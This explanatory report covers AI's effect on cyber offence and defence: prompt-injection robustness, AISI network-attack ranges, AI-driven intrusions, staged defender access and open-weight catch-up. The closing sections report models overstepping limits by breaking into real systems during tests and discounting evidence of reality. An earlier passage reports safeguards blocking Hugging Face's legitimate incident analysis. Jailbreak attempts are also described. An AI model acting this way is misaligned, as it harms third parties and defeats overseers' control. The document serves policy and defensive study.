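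Over a longer period, newer models have mostly resisted attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model. Of these, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is another example. Anthropic also called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark.

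It is much less clear that greater ability is the reason, since developers have also put more effort into training each generation to resist attacks. In the contest, models that scored higher on difficult science questions were only slightly more resistant, and with 13 models the link could easily have been chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. They also found a hint that reasoning helps, as the rerun attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time when it could reason before acting and 35% when it couldn't.

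A model's ability can also help the attacker. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, injections worked on the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, only 2.1% of the time, compared with 36.1% for the more capable GPT-4.1. Flash Lite completed only about a quarter of its ordinary tasks, so it probably failed at many of the attackers' tasks too. An agent that recognises injections may still believe false claims. Mythos 5.1 was robust on the benchmark, but it was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't check.

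The total harm from hostile instructions may grow even if agents keep getting better at resisting them. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 hostile messages a year, 2% of them work and each successful attack costs £100. The yearly loss is £2,000. A later agent is four times as resistant, so only 0.5% work. But its owner trusts it with ten times as much correspondence and with the company's payments, so it reads 10,000 hostile messages a year and each successful attack costs £5,000. The yearly loss is now £250,000. The National Academies add that a manipulation can spread from one automated step to the next, which would further raise the cost of each successful attack.

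Owners can avoid much of this by giving an agent less access than it could handle. OpenAI advises people to keep the Atlas agent logged out of websites unless a task requires an account, and to give it specific tasks instead of telling it to read their email and do whatever is needed. Atlas also asks for confirmation before some important actions, such as buying something or sending an email. Checking only after the action is of little use, because the attacks that won Gray Swan's contest generally left no trace in the agent's final reply.

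## How fast AI is strengthening attackers

An attacker who can't fool someone else's AI agent can run their own. The argument's last premise is that attackers do not gain more than defenders from the same progress in AI. Whether that holds depends on what such agents can do and how much criminals and spies have begun to use them.

### Three abilities and whom they favour

AI is improving three separate abilities that an attack can draw on: finding flaws, turning a known flaw into an exploit, and operating inside the victim's network, which means looking around, gaining further access and reaching the target. One co-author of Epoch AI's review guessed that Mythos Preview had found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it examined. The same co-author expects AI's ability to find flaws to favour defenders eventually, and the other two abilities mostly to favour attackers.

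Searching for flaws should favour defenders in the long run if a thorough search leaves attackers little to find, especially when developers search before release. The co-author still expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult because people are slow to install patches.

Exploits are much less useful to defenders than to attackers. A maintainer can add the calendar library's missing length check without knowing how to take over a machine through it. An exploit does prove that a report deserves attention, and it can help a company with tens of thousands of unrepaired flaws decide which to fix first. But an attacker needs an exploit to make any use of a flaw. In 2025, people catalogued about 48,000 flaws and rated about 4,000 of them critical, but the US government added only around 240 to its list of flaws that attackers have used. The co-author thinks attackers mostly lacked the time to exploit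 the rest, and that AI will give them that time.

That hasn't shown up in the list so far. By November 2026 the year's catalogue was roughly twice as long as 2025's, but the government was adding flaws to its list at about the same rate. AI can write exploits, as OpenAI's 948 exploited kernel flaws show. Perhaps criminals don't yet have models that good, or the government hasn't noticed everything they do. A lack of exploits may also never have been the main thing limiting attackers, because an intruder with a stolen password often doesn't need one.

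Operating inside a network used to require a skilled person at a keyboard for hours or days. The co-author thinks AI's progress at this work strongly favours attackers and could raise the already large cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more. The size of that increase is a guess, but there is good reason to expect the problem to last. Even if software flaws run out and exploits lose their value, intruders can still use forgotten passwords and accounts with too much access, which organisations keep creating.

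### Simulated attacks on company networks

The best public measurements of this third ability come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for models to attack. AISI earlier relied on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model breaks into a small system to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. But each challenge tests only a few skills, while a real intrusion requires many actions in the right order.

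AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", an imitation company network. The model starts with access to the network and tries to take data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI groups the steps into nine milestones so that a partial attack receives partial credit (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

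Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026) is sceptical of the excitement over these results, but treats the full takeover as more significant than the model's scores on isolated challenges. It adds that Opus 4.6 was not far behind in its best run.

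A long attack can go from impossible to common with a fairly small improvement in the model. Suppose every step has the same chance of success, p, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing all 32 steps is then

P = p^32

A model that completes each step 96.3% of the time finishes 30% of its attempts, while one that completes each step 98.4% of the time finishes 60%. This is only a rough picture, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry a step, but it helps explain why results on these ranges improved so quickly.

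| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run |
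| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | every completed run |

The rise from three successes to six with the later version of Mythos Preview could be luck, since each version had only ten attempts. The later version's three successes on Cooling Tower, a range that imitates a site with industrial equipment, are stronger evidence of improvement because no model had completed that range before. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure wasn't evidence of how it would handle the industrial part.

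AISI also estimates how fast the underlying skills are growing. It takes a set of narrower hacking tasks, estimates how long an expert needs for each one, and works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the answer was 16 minutes. If this length doubles every D months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

where H₀ is the starting length. In November 2025 AISI put D at eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, the first figure gives 45 minutes after a year and the second gives about 94.

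Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than either trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed all six tasks estimated at eight hours or more on every attempt, although AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the tests were too easy to show where the model's reliability would begin to fall. AISI did not know whether the two models had started a faster trend. Its 4.7-month estimate for the older trend also depends on a handful of long tasks, and it had timed people on only a little over a third of the whole set. But dropping any single model from the data moves that estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

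### A network with real protections

The Last Ones was easy in that nobody was defending it and a model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the tests couldn't show how it would do against good security.

On 1 December 2026, the institute published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps and that Britain's NCSC helped review its design. The network has three separate parts, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for malicious activity. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The model started with a connection to the network but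 no account on it, and had to gain administrator control of the research section.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra managed this in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the successful models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges. AISI calls this a rapid advance since April.

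Cost also fell quickly. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, but took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Few "pen testers", professionals whom companies pay to attack their own networks, would work 15 hours for $168, so the April blog post's question about an expensive pen tester now has a fairly clear answer.

Zero Energy was still easier than a well-run company's network in several ways. The protective software worked automatically, but no person or AI followed up on its alerts. Someone monitoring them would have had fifteen hours to notice the attack. AISI had also switched off one group of Windows protections that didn't work properly in the simulation, and used software updates from before September. A mistake in setting up the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so a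 criminal with an ordinary account should do worse.

Other differences could make real networks easier to attack. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that most organisations have. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now use, and it is unclear whether those help attackers or defenders. AISI thinks a bigger budget or a person steering the agent might improve the results, but it didn't test how much the models would help a human attacker.

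The absence of defenders probably matters most. In the simple model above, an attacker that succeeds at each step 98.4% of the time completes a 32-step attack 60% of the time. Adding ten ordinary steps would lower that to 51%. Adding instead one point where a defender stops half of all intruders would lower it to 30%. Detection and response are therefore likely to help more than extra steps, because a capable agent can get through a long series of routine obstacles.

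### Attacks that people have recorded

Real attackers were using AI before these tests. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that in autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Booz Allen's report also says that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in one Asian country. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells security services, uses these cases to argue for more spending on such services, but other organisations have recorded similar attacks.

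In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale application". According to the report and Google's announcement of it, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the company had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google discovered it first and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

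Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack on 16 November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the attackers' tools traded stealth for speed. They succeeded without human help but left plenty of traces for investigators.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's NCSC has also seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. The attackers mostly used agent software that security professionals had written for testing networks, and paired it with open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool was reportedly used in an October intrusion at the European Commission. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

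According to the NCSC, these agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. They had not used any new kind of weakness or given attackers any ability that a typical attacker lacked. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be quieter.

At the time of the NCSC's annual review three weeks earlier, experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). This is compatible with the NCSC's later statement about "a marked rise", because attackers can use AI in many more intrusions by exploiting old flaws, exposed keys and unprotected services instead of the flaws AI has just found. But the NCSC gives no count of incidents in either case, so "a marked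 rise" could mean a few dozen attacks or several thousand.

The recorded attacks therefore look much cruder than those in AISI's tests. Attackers may be using weaker models than the two that solved Zero Energy, or they may have no reason to try anything clever while simple methods still work. The records are also biased toward attacks that someone noticed, so an agent that quietly exploited an unknown flaw would be the least likely to appear in them.

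Some accidents suggest that the abilities shown in the tests carry over to live systems. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Booz Allen reports that in the July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a model went further, discovering new flaws and breaking into another organisation's working network.

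Another important measure is the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first exploitation. Good data on it predate the large improvement in exploit-writing in 2026, so they can't show how much difference the new models made. In May 2025 the NCSC said that this time had shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. Even a few days gives defenders very little time, because on the installation curve that Lohn and Jackson used, only about 3% of machines have a patch five days after it appears.

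### Why small organisations may lose most

The Epoch AI co-author points out that some of the targets skilled attackers have left alone would have been profitable. A small company may be worth more to a criminal than the attack would cost, but still escape because the criminal's few experts are busy with bigger victims.

Being unprofitable to attack and being overlooked for lack of labour are separate protections, as a simple calculation shows. An attack is worth making if

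p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is what the attacker gains from success and C is the cost of trying. Suppose a gang has three experts who cost $100 an hour. An intrusion takes 20 hours, so C is $2,000, and half of them succeed. Any organisation worth more than $4,000 to the gang is then a profitable target. Yet the three experts can make only about 300 attempts a year. If 10,000 organisations are worth more than $4,000, at least 9,700 of them go untouched for lack of labour.

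If the gang has an agent that makes each attempt for $168, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, any organisation worth more than $336 becomes a profitable target. The $600,000 that used to pay for 300 attempts now pays for about 3,570, and the gang no longer needs an expert for each one. The owner of a $4,000 target would have to cut the attacker's chance of success from 50% to about 4% to make the attack unprofitable again.

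The example exaggerates the change, because criminals have other costs. Somebody still has to negotiate a ransom and hide the money, and a gang may not have access to a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. But those costs can fall too, and even if an attack cost several times more than in the example, many targets would be worth attacking that weren't before.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains why the victims may not respond in time. It argues that many companies, which it calls "trailing-edge organizations", do not fit the usual assumption in discussions of the offence-defence balance that defenders bear the cost of poor security and can spend more as the danger grows. These companies invest very little in security today and rely on systems that make flaws easier for attackers to find. Small organisations often lack the budget to do otherwise, and some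 of them provide critical infrastructure.

An even balance between the best attackers and the best defenders would do little to protect these organisations. A bank can buy AI monitoring and employ people to act on its alerts, but the hospital with the abandoned appointment system may have neither the money nor anyone to ask for help. In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-assisted threats and a large number that don't.

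Both predictions came before the 2026 models, and the evidence since then is consistent with them but doesn't prove them. The NCSC said in November that established good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. That is encouraging for anyone who follows the advice, but trailing-edge organisations are by definition the ones that mostly don't. However, the agency hasn't published a breakdown by organisation size, and the best-known victim so far, the European Commission, is large.

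The British government plans to consult on changing the incentives by making technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause. This would shift some of the cost to firms that can afford to reduce the risk, but it would do nothing about products whose makers have already closed.

### Judgements about who gains more

Most published judgements agree that attackers will gain more at first. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, a 2026 National Academies report, bases this conclusion on differences in the work the two sides do. Attackers can readily use AI to find a flaw, write an exploit or deceive an employee in fewer, faster steps. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and maintain systems that other people depend on, and AI can't shorten this work as easily. The report takes account of recent models, but its conclusion is expert opinion, and it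 acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's performance at either attack or defence.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, came to a similar conclusion in September 2026. An attacker's agent can tell when it has succeeded, because the exploit either works or doesn't, and automated systems handle such clear signals well. A defender's agent often has no comparable signal, because a quiet month may mean that the defences worked, that nobody attacked or that nobody noticed an attack.

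Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker's agent that fails can usually try again, but a defender's agent acts on the systems it is supposed to protect, so a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business just as an intruder could. Chismon therefore thinks a person must weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which removes much of the speed that makes agents attractive. Chismon advises organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as summarising intelligence for analysts, and to decide what else to automate partly by how easily they could reverse a mistake.

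This reasoning is persuasive for live networks but weaker for software development. A developer can test an AI-written patch on a copy of the program before anyone depends on it, and a proof checker gives at least as clear a signal as a working exploit. This difference fits what the Epoch AI co-author expects, which is that defenders will do best at finding flaws and worst against intrusions.

In the longer term, the National Academies think defenders may gain an advantage that attackers can't easily copy. AI could check a network continuously, linking the search for flaws to repairs and intrusion detection. The defender's AI would have more information to use, because a defender can examine every machine and record on its own network, while an intruder has to discover them one at a time. The NCSC's annual review gives nearly the same reason for expecting the "structural advantage" to stay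 with defenders. They own the environment, can change it and can decide what counts as normal behaviour.

Some early evidence supports this. The British government extended a four-week trial of AI on its own networks after it began to produce results, and the project found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical. The government has also allocated £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive agents. But Chismon, from the agency building that network, says defenders can't yet rely on agentic defence. The advantage also helps only owners who use it. A hospital can't benefit from its right to inspect the appointment system if it doesn't know it still has that system.

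Older work is more useful for its reasoning than for its forecasts. For example, Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier warned in 2025 that AI would leave people less time to patch, and that warning still holds. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that deciding which side is ahead may not be useful, since the goal is to help defence either way. It instead examines how AI shifts the balance, and shows that people use "balance" to mean several things, including how difficult an attack is and how much damage it does.

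These measures can move in different directions. If AI lets criminals break into ten times as many small companies, but better internal barriers keep each intruder from getting far, attacking has become easier while the damage from each attack has fallen. AISI's $168 run is good evidence only about how easy attacking is. In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response to learn more about the damage. In these ranges, a model would have to avoid defenders who can interrupt it.

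## Giving defenders the strongest models first

If attackers gain more than defenders from the same model, a developer can try staged access, which means giving selected defenders access to a new model first. Later the developer releases the model to everyone with safeguards that block dangerous requests, and makes exceptions for security professionals whose identity it has checked. This gives defenders some time to find and fix flaws before attackers can search for them with an equally good model.

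### Two programmes

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software received Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic said it would not release to the public. It planned to develop safeguards for later models of the same strength and to test those safeguards first on a weaker model, where a failure would matter less.

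On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It also said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, and *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic had been improving them for months, so they may have passed their last tests that week, but the two statements suggest that the decision was close.

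The public version, Fable 5, has filters that send any request that seems to concern cybersecurity to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing's members received Mythos 5, which is the same model without those filters. On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger scheme, with three levels of access, that security teams can apply to join.

OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. By 7 May it had three levels, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how they differ. Ordinary GPT-5.5 will not write an exploit for a publicly known flaw. The version for verified defenders will, so they can check whether a fix works. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI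 gave to a small group protecting critical infrastructure, will also run the exploit against a live server.

OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber is meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable, so the company has to decide whom to trust with the extra permission. An identity check establishes who users are, but not whether they are allowed to attack the server they name. OpenAI expects to widen access as it gets better at verifying that authorization.

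### What the head start could buy

There were 63 days between Glasswing's launch and the general release. Suppose a partner found a flaw on the first day and the maintainers published a patch 14 days later, which is about average for the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source software. People then had 49 days to install it. On the installation curve that Lohn and Jackson used, the share of machines protected by 9 June would be

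1 − e^(−49/144) ≈ 0.29

or about 29%. Most flaws would do worse, because partners didn't find them all on the first day. If they found flaws at a steady rate, the average share would be only 12%, since nothing found after 26 May would have a patch by 9 June.

This is an illustration based on old deployment data, and real products differ widely. Browsers update themselves much faster than the curve assumes, while many open-source flaws wait months for a patch. The curve is more useful for showing how much a longer head start would be worth:

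| Length of head start | Protected, if found on the first day | Protected on average, if found at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 29% | 12% |
| 4 months | 53% | 26% |
| 7 months | 75% | 43% |

The head start may well have lasted longer than 63 days, because Fable 5's safeguards are supposed to keep its hacking ability from the public. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model respond as if it had no safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. But AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing, and Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out completely. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone uses them widely.

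OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.5 also shortened the head start in one respect. It came around 23 April, about 16 days after Glasswing began, and in AISI's tests the model took over the simulated company network as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, so from late April defenders' lead over attackers depended less on exclusive access to a model than on two companies' filters.

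Publishing patches also reduces the defenders' head start, because attackers can study each patch with weaker models. Aspen Digital (2026), a technology policy programme, cites a tracker showing an average of under one day between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation. That average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so most flaws are less urgent. But the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of exploited flaws has risen from 32 to 43 days, so even flaws known to be dangerous stay open for weeks.

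### How quickly others catch up

Safeguards can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download, so defenders' head start ends, at the latest, when an open-weight model is as good as theirs. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

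Epoch AI reached a similar figure by combining benchmarks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

A lag measured before a jump in ability doesn't show how long others will take to copy the jump, and AISI warned that its July figure could not be used to predict when open models would match Mythos Preview. Some early evidence came the same month, when AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step company attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. When it had to write exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript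 engine, it never gained full control, while the best models did so about 20 times. The joint test didn't measure the lag in months, but Kimi K3 performed well below the best models.

That changed within months. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model, whose weights came out in November, matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on a small company network, Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to mean anything. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. A successful attack cost about $42. Neither model could break into Zero Energy, and none of the networks had people defending them.

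Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. An open-weight model therefore reached roughly the ability that Glasswing's partners had received about seven months earlier, at least for attacking networks. On the illustrative curve, seven months is enough time to protect three-quarters of machines from a flaw found on the first day. AISI thinks the lag has held roughly steady, and Britain's NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones sometime in 2027.

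Maier (2026) says in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. The model still refused none of AISI's tasks. Both can be true because writing an exploit and moving through a network are separate abilities, but the results suggest that reducing one doesn't make a model safe to publish.

Some people argue that attackers don't need to wait for a better model, because older ones can do the same work with the right harness, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its tasks. Aspen Digital reports that the security engineer Niels Provos used Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both commercially available, to reproduce findings like those of Mythos Preview. It also reports AISLE's claim that widely available and open-source models matched or beat Mythos Preview's results on some open-source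 programs.

What the model is given beforehand matters a great deal in such tests. AISLE's small open models, for example, only had to recognise flaws that somebody had already located. Aspen Digital doesn't report how much Provos's models knew in advance. Anyone repeating a published finding knows there is something to find, which saves an attacker most of the searching. Even so, Arizona State University's work on the Linux kernel supports the same conclusion, since better organisation alone doubled what older models found there.

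Rivals can also catch up by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

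The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at writing exploits. A model trained on another model's answers plausibly learns little about requests that the other model declines. If so, safeguards against hacking also slow the spread of hacking skill to rivals. Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 that looks for distillation and sends such requests to a weaker model. But the quick improvement from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro shows that such protection, if it works at all, doesn't last long.

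### Who gets in, and who decides

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members mainly by how many people depend on their software. For most of the organisations it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing members this way makes sense if the aim is to protect as many machines as possible in a few months, because a fix from Apple or Microsoft reaches everyone who installs the update.

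The programme leaves out nearly everyone else. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but about 200 organisations had joined by June, at most one in a thousand of those. The first group had few members from power, water or healthcare, and the expansion partly corrected this. A company that makes appointment systems for a few dozen hospitals would still not qualify.

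OpenAI opened its security model to thousands of developers, while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a select few companies, according to Neowin. A wider programme reaches more of the neglected software, but an attacker is also more likely to be admitted or to steal a member's password. As an invented example, suppose each member has a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker in. The chance of at least one leak is 18% with 200 members and over 99% with 5,000. The contractors who got into Mythos Preview in April showed that even a tightly restricted model can reach the wrong people.

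Safeguards can hinder honest defenders too. After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, its staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse the evidence. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. Aspen Digital concludes that organisations need to have a capable model in place before an incident, and that it shouldn't depend on another company's policies. Prior approval under a scheme like OpenAI's might have helped, but a defender responding to a break-in has no time to apply.

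The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* emphasises the opposite risk, that developers cannot enforce guardrails once people have downloaded a model's weights. Attackers can use the model that helped Hugging Face investigate an intruder just as easily as Hugging Face did.

At first the developers alone decided who got access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be better placed to run such projects. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic suspended both new models because of a US government export order, which followed a report of a jailbreak. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Defenders with access to Mythos 5 also lost it for those 18 days. Anthropic then published tests of the same jailbreak on less capable commercial models, which Aspen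 Digital reads as an indirect challenge to the order.

An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary arrangement under which companies show their strongest models to the government up to 30 days before release. Bills introduced in July would let officials restrict or shut down a model that threatens catastrophic harm. Aspen Digital thinks this focus on restrictions is misplaced and wants the government to supply critical infrastructure with models, harnesses and training. It warns that handing out models alone would produce "noise without signal", because many defenders have no experience judging a model's findings.

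Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that freely available models have made the argument about restrictions pointless. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, predicts that guardrails will fail in the long term because people will share open models without them.

Schneier overstates when he says that small open models are already as good as the leading ones, because AISI measured a clear gap between them the same month. He is probably right about the long term, but staged access was never likely to keep an ability from attackers permanently, and its supporters mostly claim that it buys time. A few months is plenty for a browser maker that can update nearly all its users within weeks. It helps very little at a hospital that patches every three months, and it doesn't help a hospital whose supplier has closed.

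### Training agents to attack

In a February 2026 position paper, Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders should deliberately train agents to attack, not just use general-purpose models. An agent that carries out whole attacks would show which flaws attackers will use and how they will combine them, which a list of flaws doesn't show. Hacking also suits reinforcement learning, since an exploit clearly works or fails.

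The paper proposes keeping these agents in isolated, closely audited copies of real systems, where operators record every action. Developers would test each version and use the results to decide where it may run. They would then use the records of successful attacks to produce patches and to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws. They would release these defensive agents but not the original ones.

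The paper considers three objections. The first is that training expert AI hackers may be difficult, because good records of real attacks are scarce and current agents handle specialist tools poorly. The paper accepts much of this. The second is that criminals may avoid agents that are unreliable or easy to notice. The paper replies that criminals have often adopted crude tools once they were cheap, and Google and the NCSC have since recorded attacks that support this reply, in which attackers used noisy agents. The third is that AI progress may stall, to which the paper replies that planning on a slowdown would be risky.

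The paper's account of AI capabilities was soon out of date. It described existing agents as able to find only non-critical flaws, and the best score it listed on the CyberGym benchmark was 28.9%. Microsoft's system later scored 96.5%, though perhaps under different conditions. Two months after the paper appeared, Mythos Preview was finding critical flaws without special training in hacking. That weakens the case for building dedicated attackers, because defenders can get most of the same help by running a leading general-purpose model without its safeguards, which is roughly what Glasswing's members do.

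Building one would also have drawbacks that the paper treats lightly. A model trained to attack would be an obvious target for theft, and no leading developer says it can keep its weights from the most capable states. The model would also find more flaws when maintainers already can't repair the known ones fast enough. The plan to release only defensive agents is also doubtful. Zhuo and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that removing attack examples from training data doesn't work, because the ability to hack comes from general reasoning about code. An agent that is good at tracing the cause of a flaw would have that ability too. Its developer could restrict its use while running it on the company's own servers, but not after publishing its weights.

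The whole proposal depends on keeping the models isolated, which several well-funded organisations failed to do in 2026. Four companies' models reached real systems during security tests. OpenAI's models carried out the July intrusion at Hugging Face and spent about two and a half days inside its systems. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases, the earliest from April, and later disclosed a fourth. AISI also reported that agents in one of its routine tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

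In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concluded that the company's models had behaved in a misaligned way. Their instructions said they were in a simulation, but they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. A setup mistake had given them internet access, so better isolation would have prevented the harm whatever they believed. An agent trained specifically to attack would need even stricter isolation, because the same mistake would give internet access to a system built to break into whatever it can reach.
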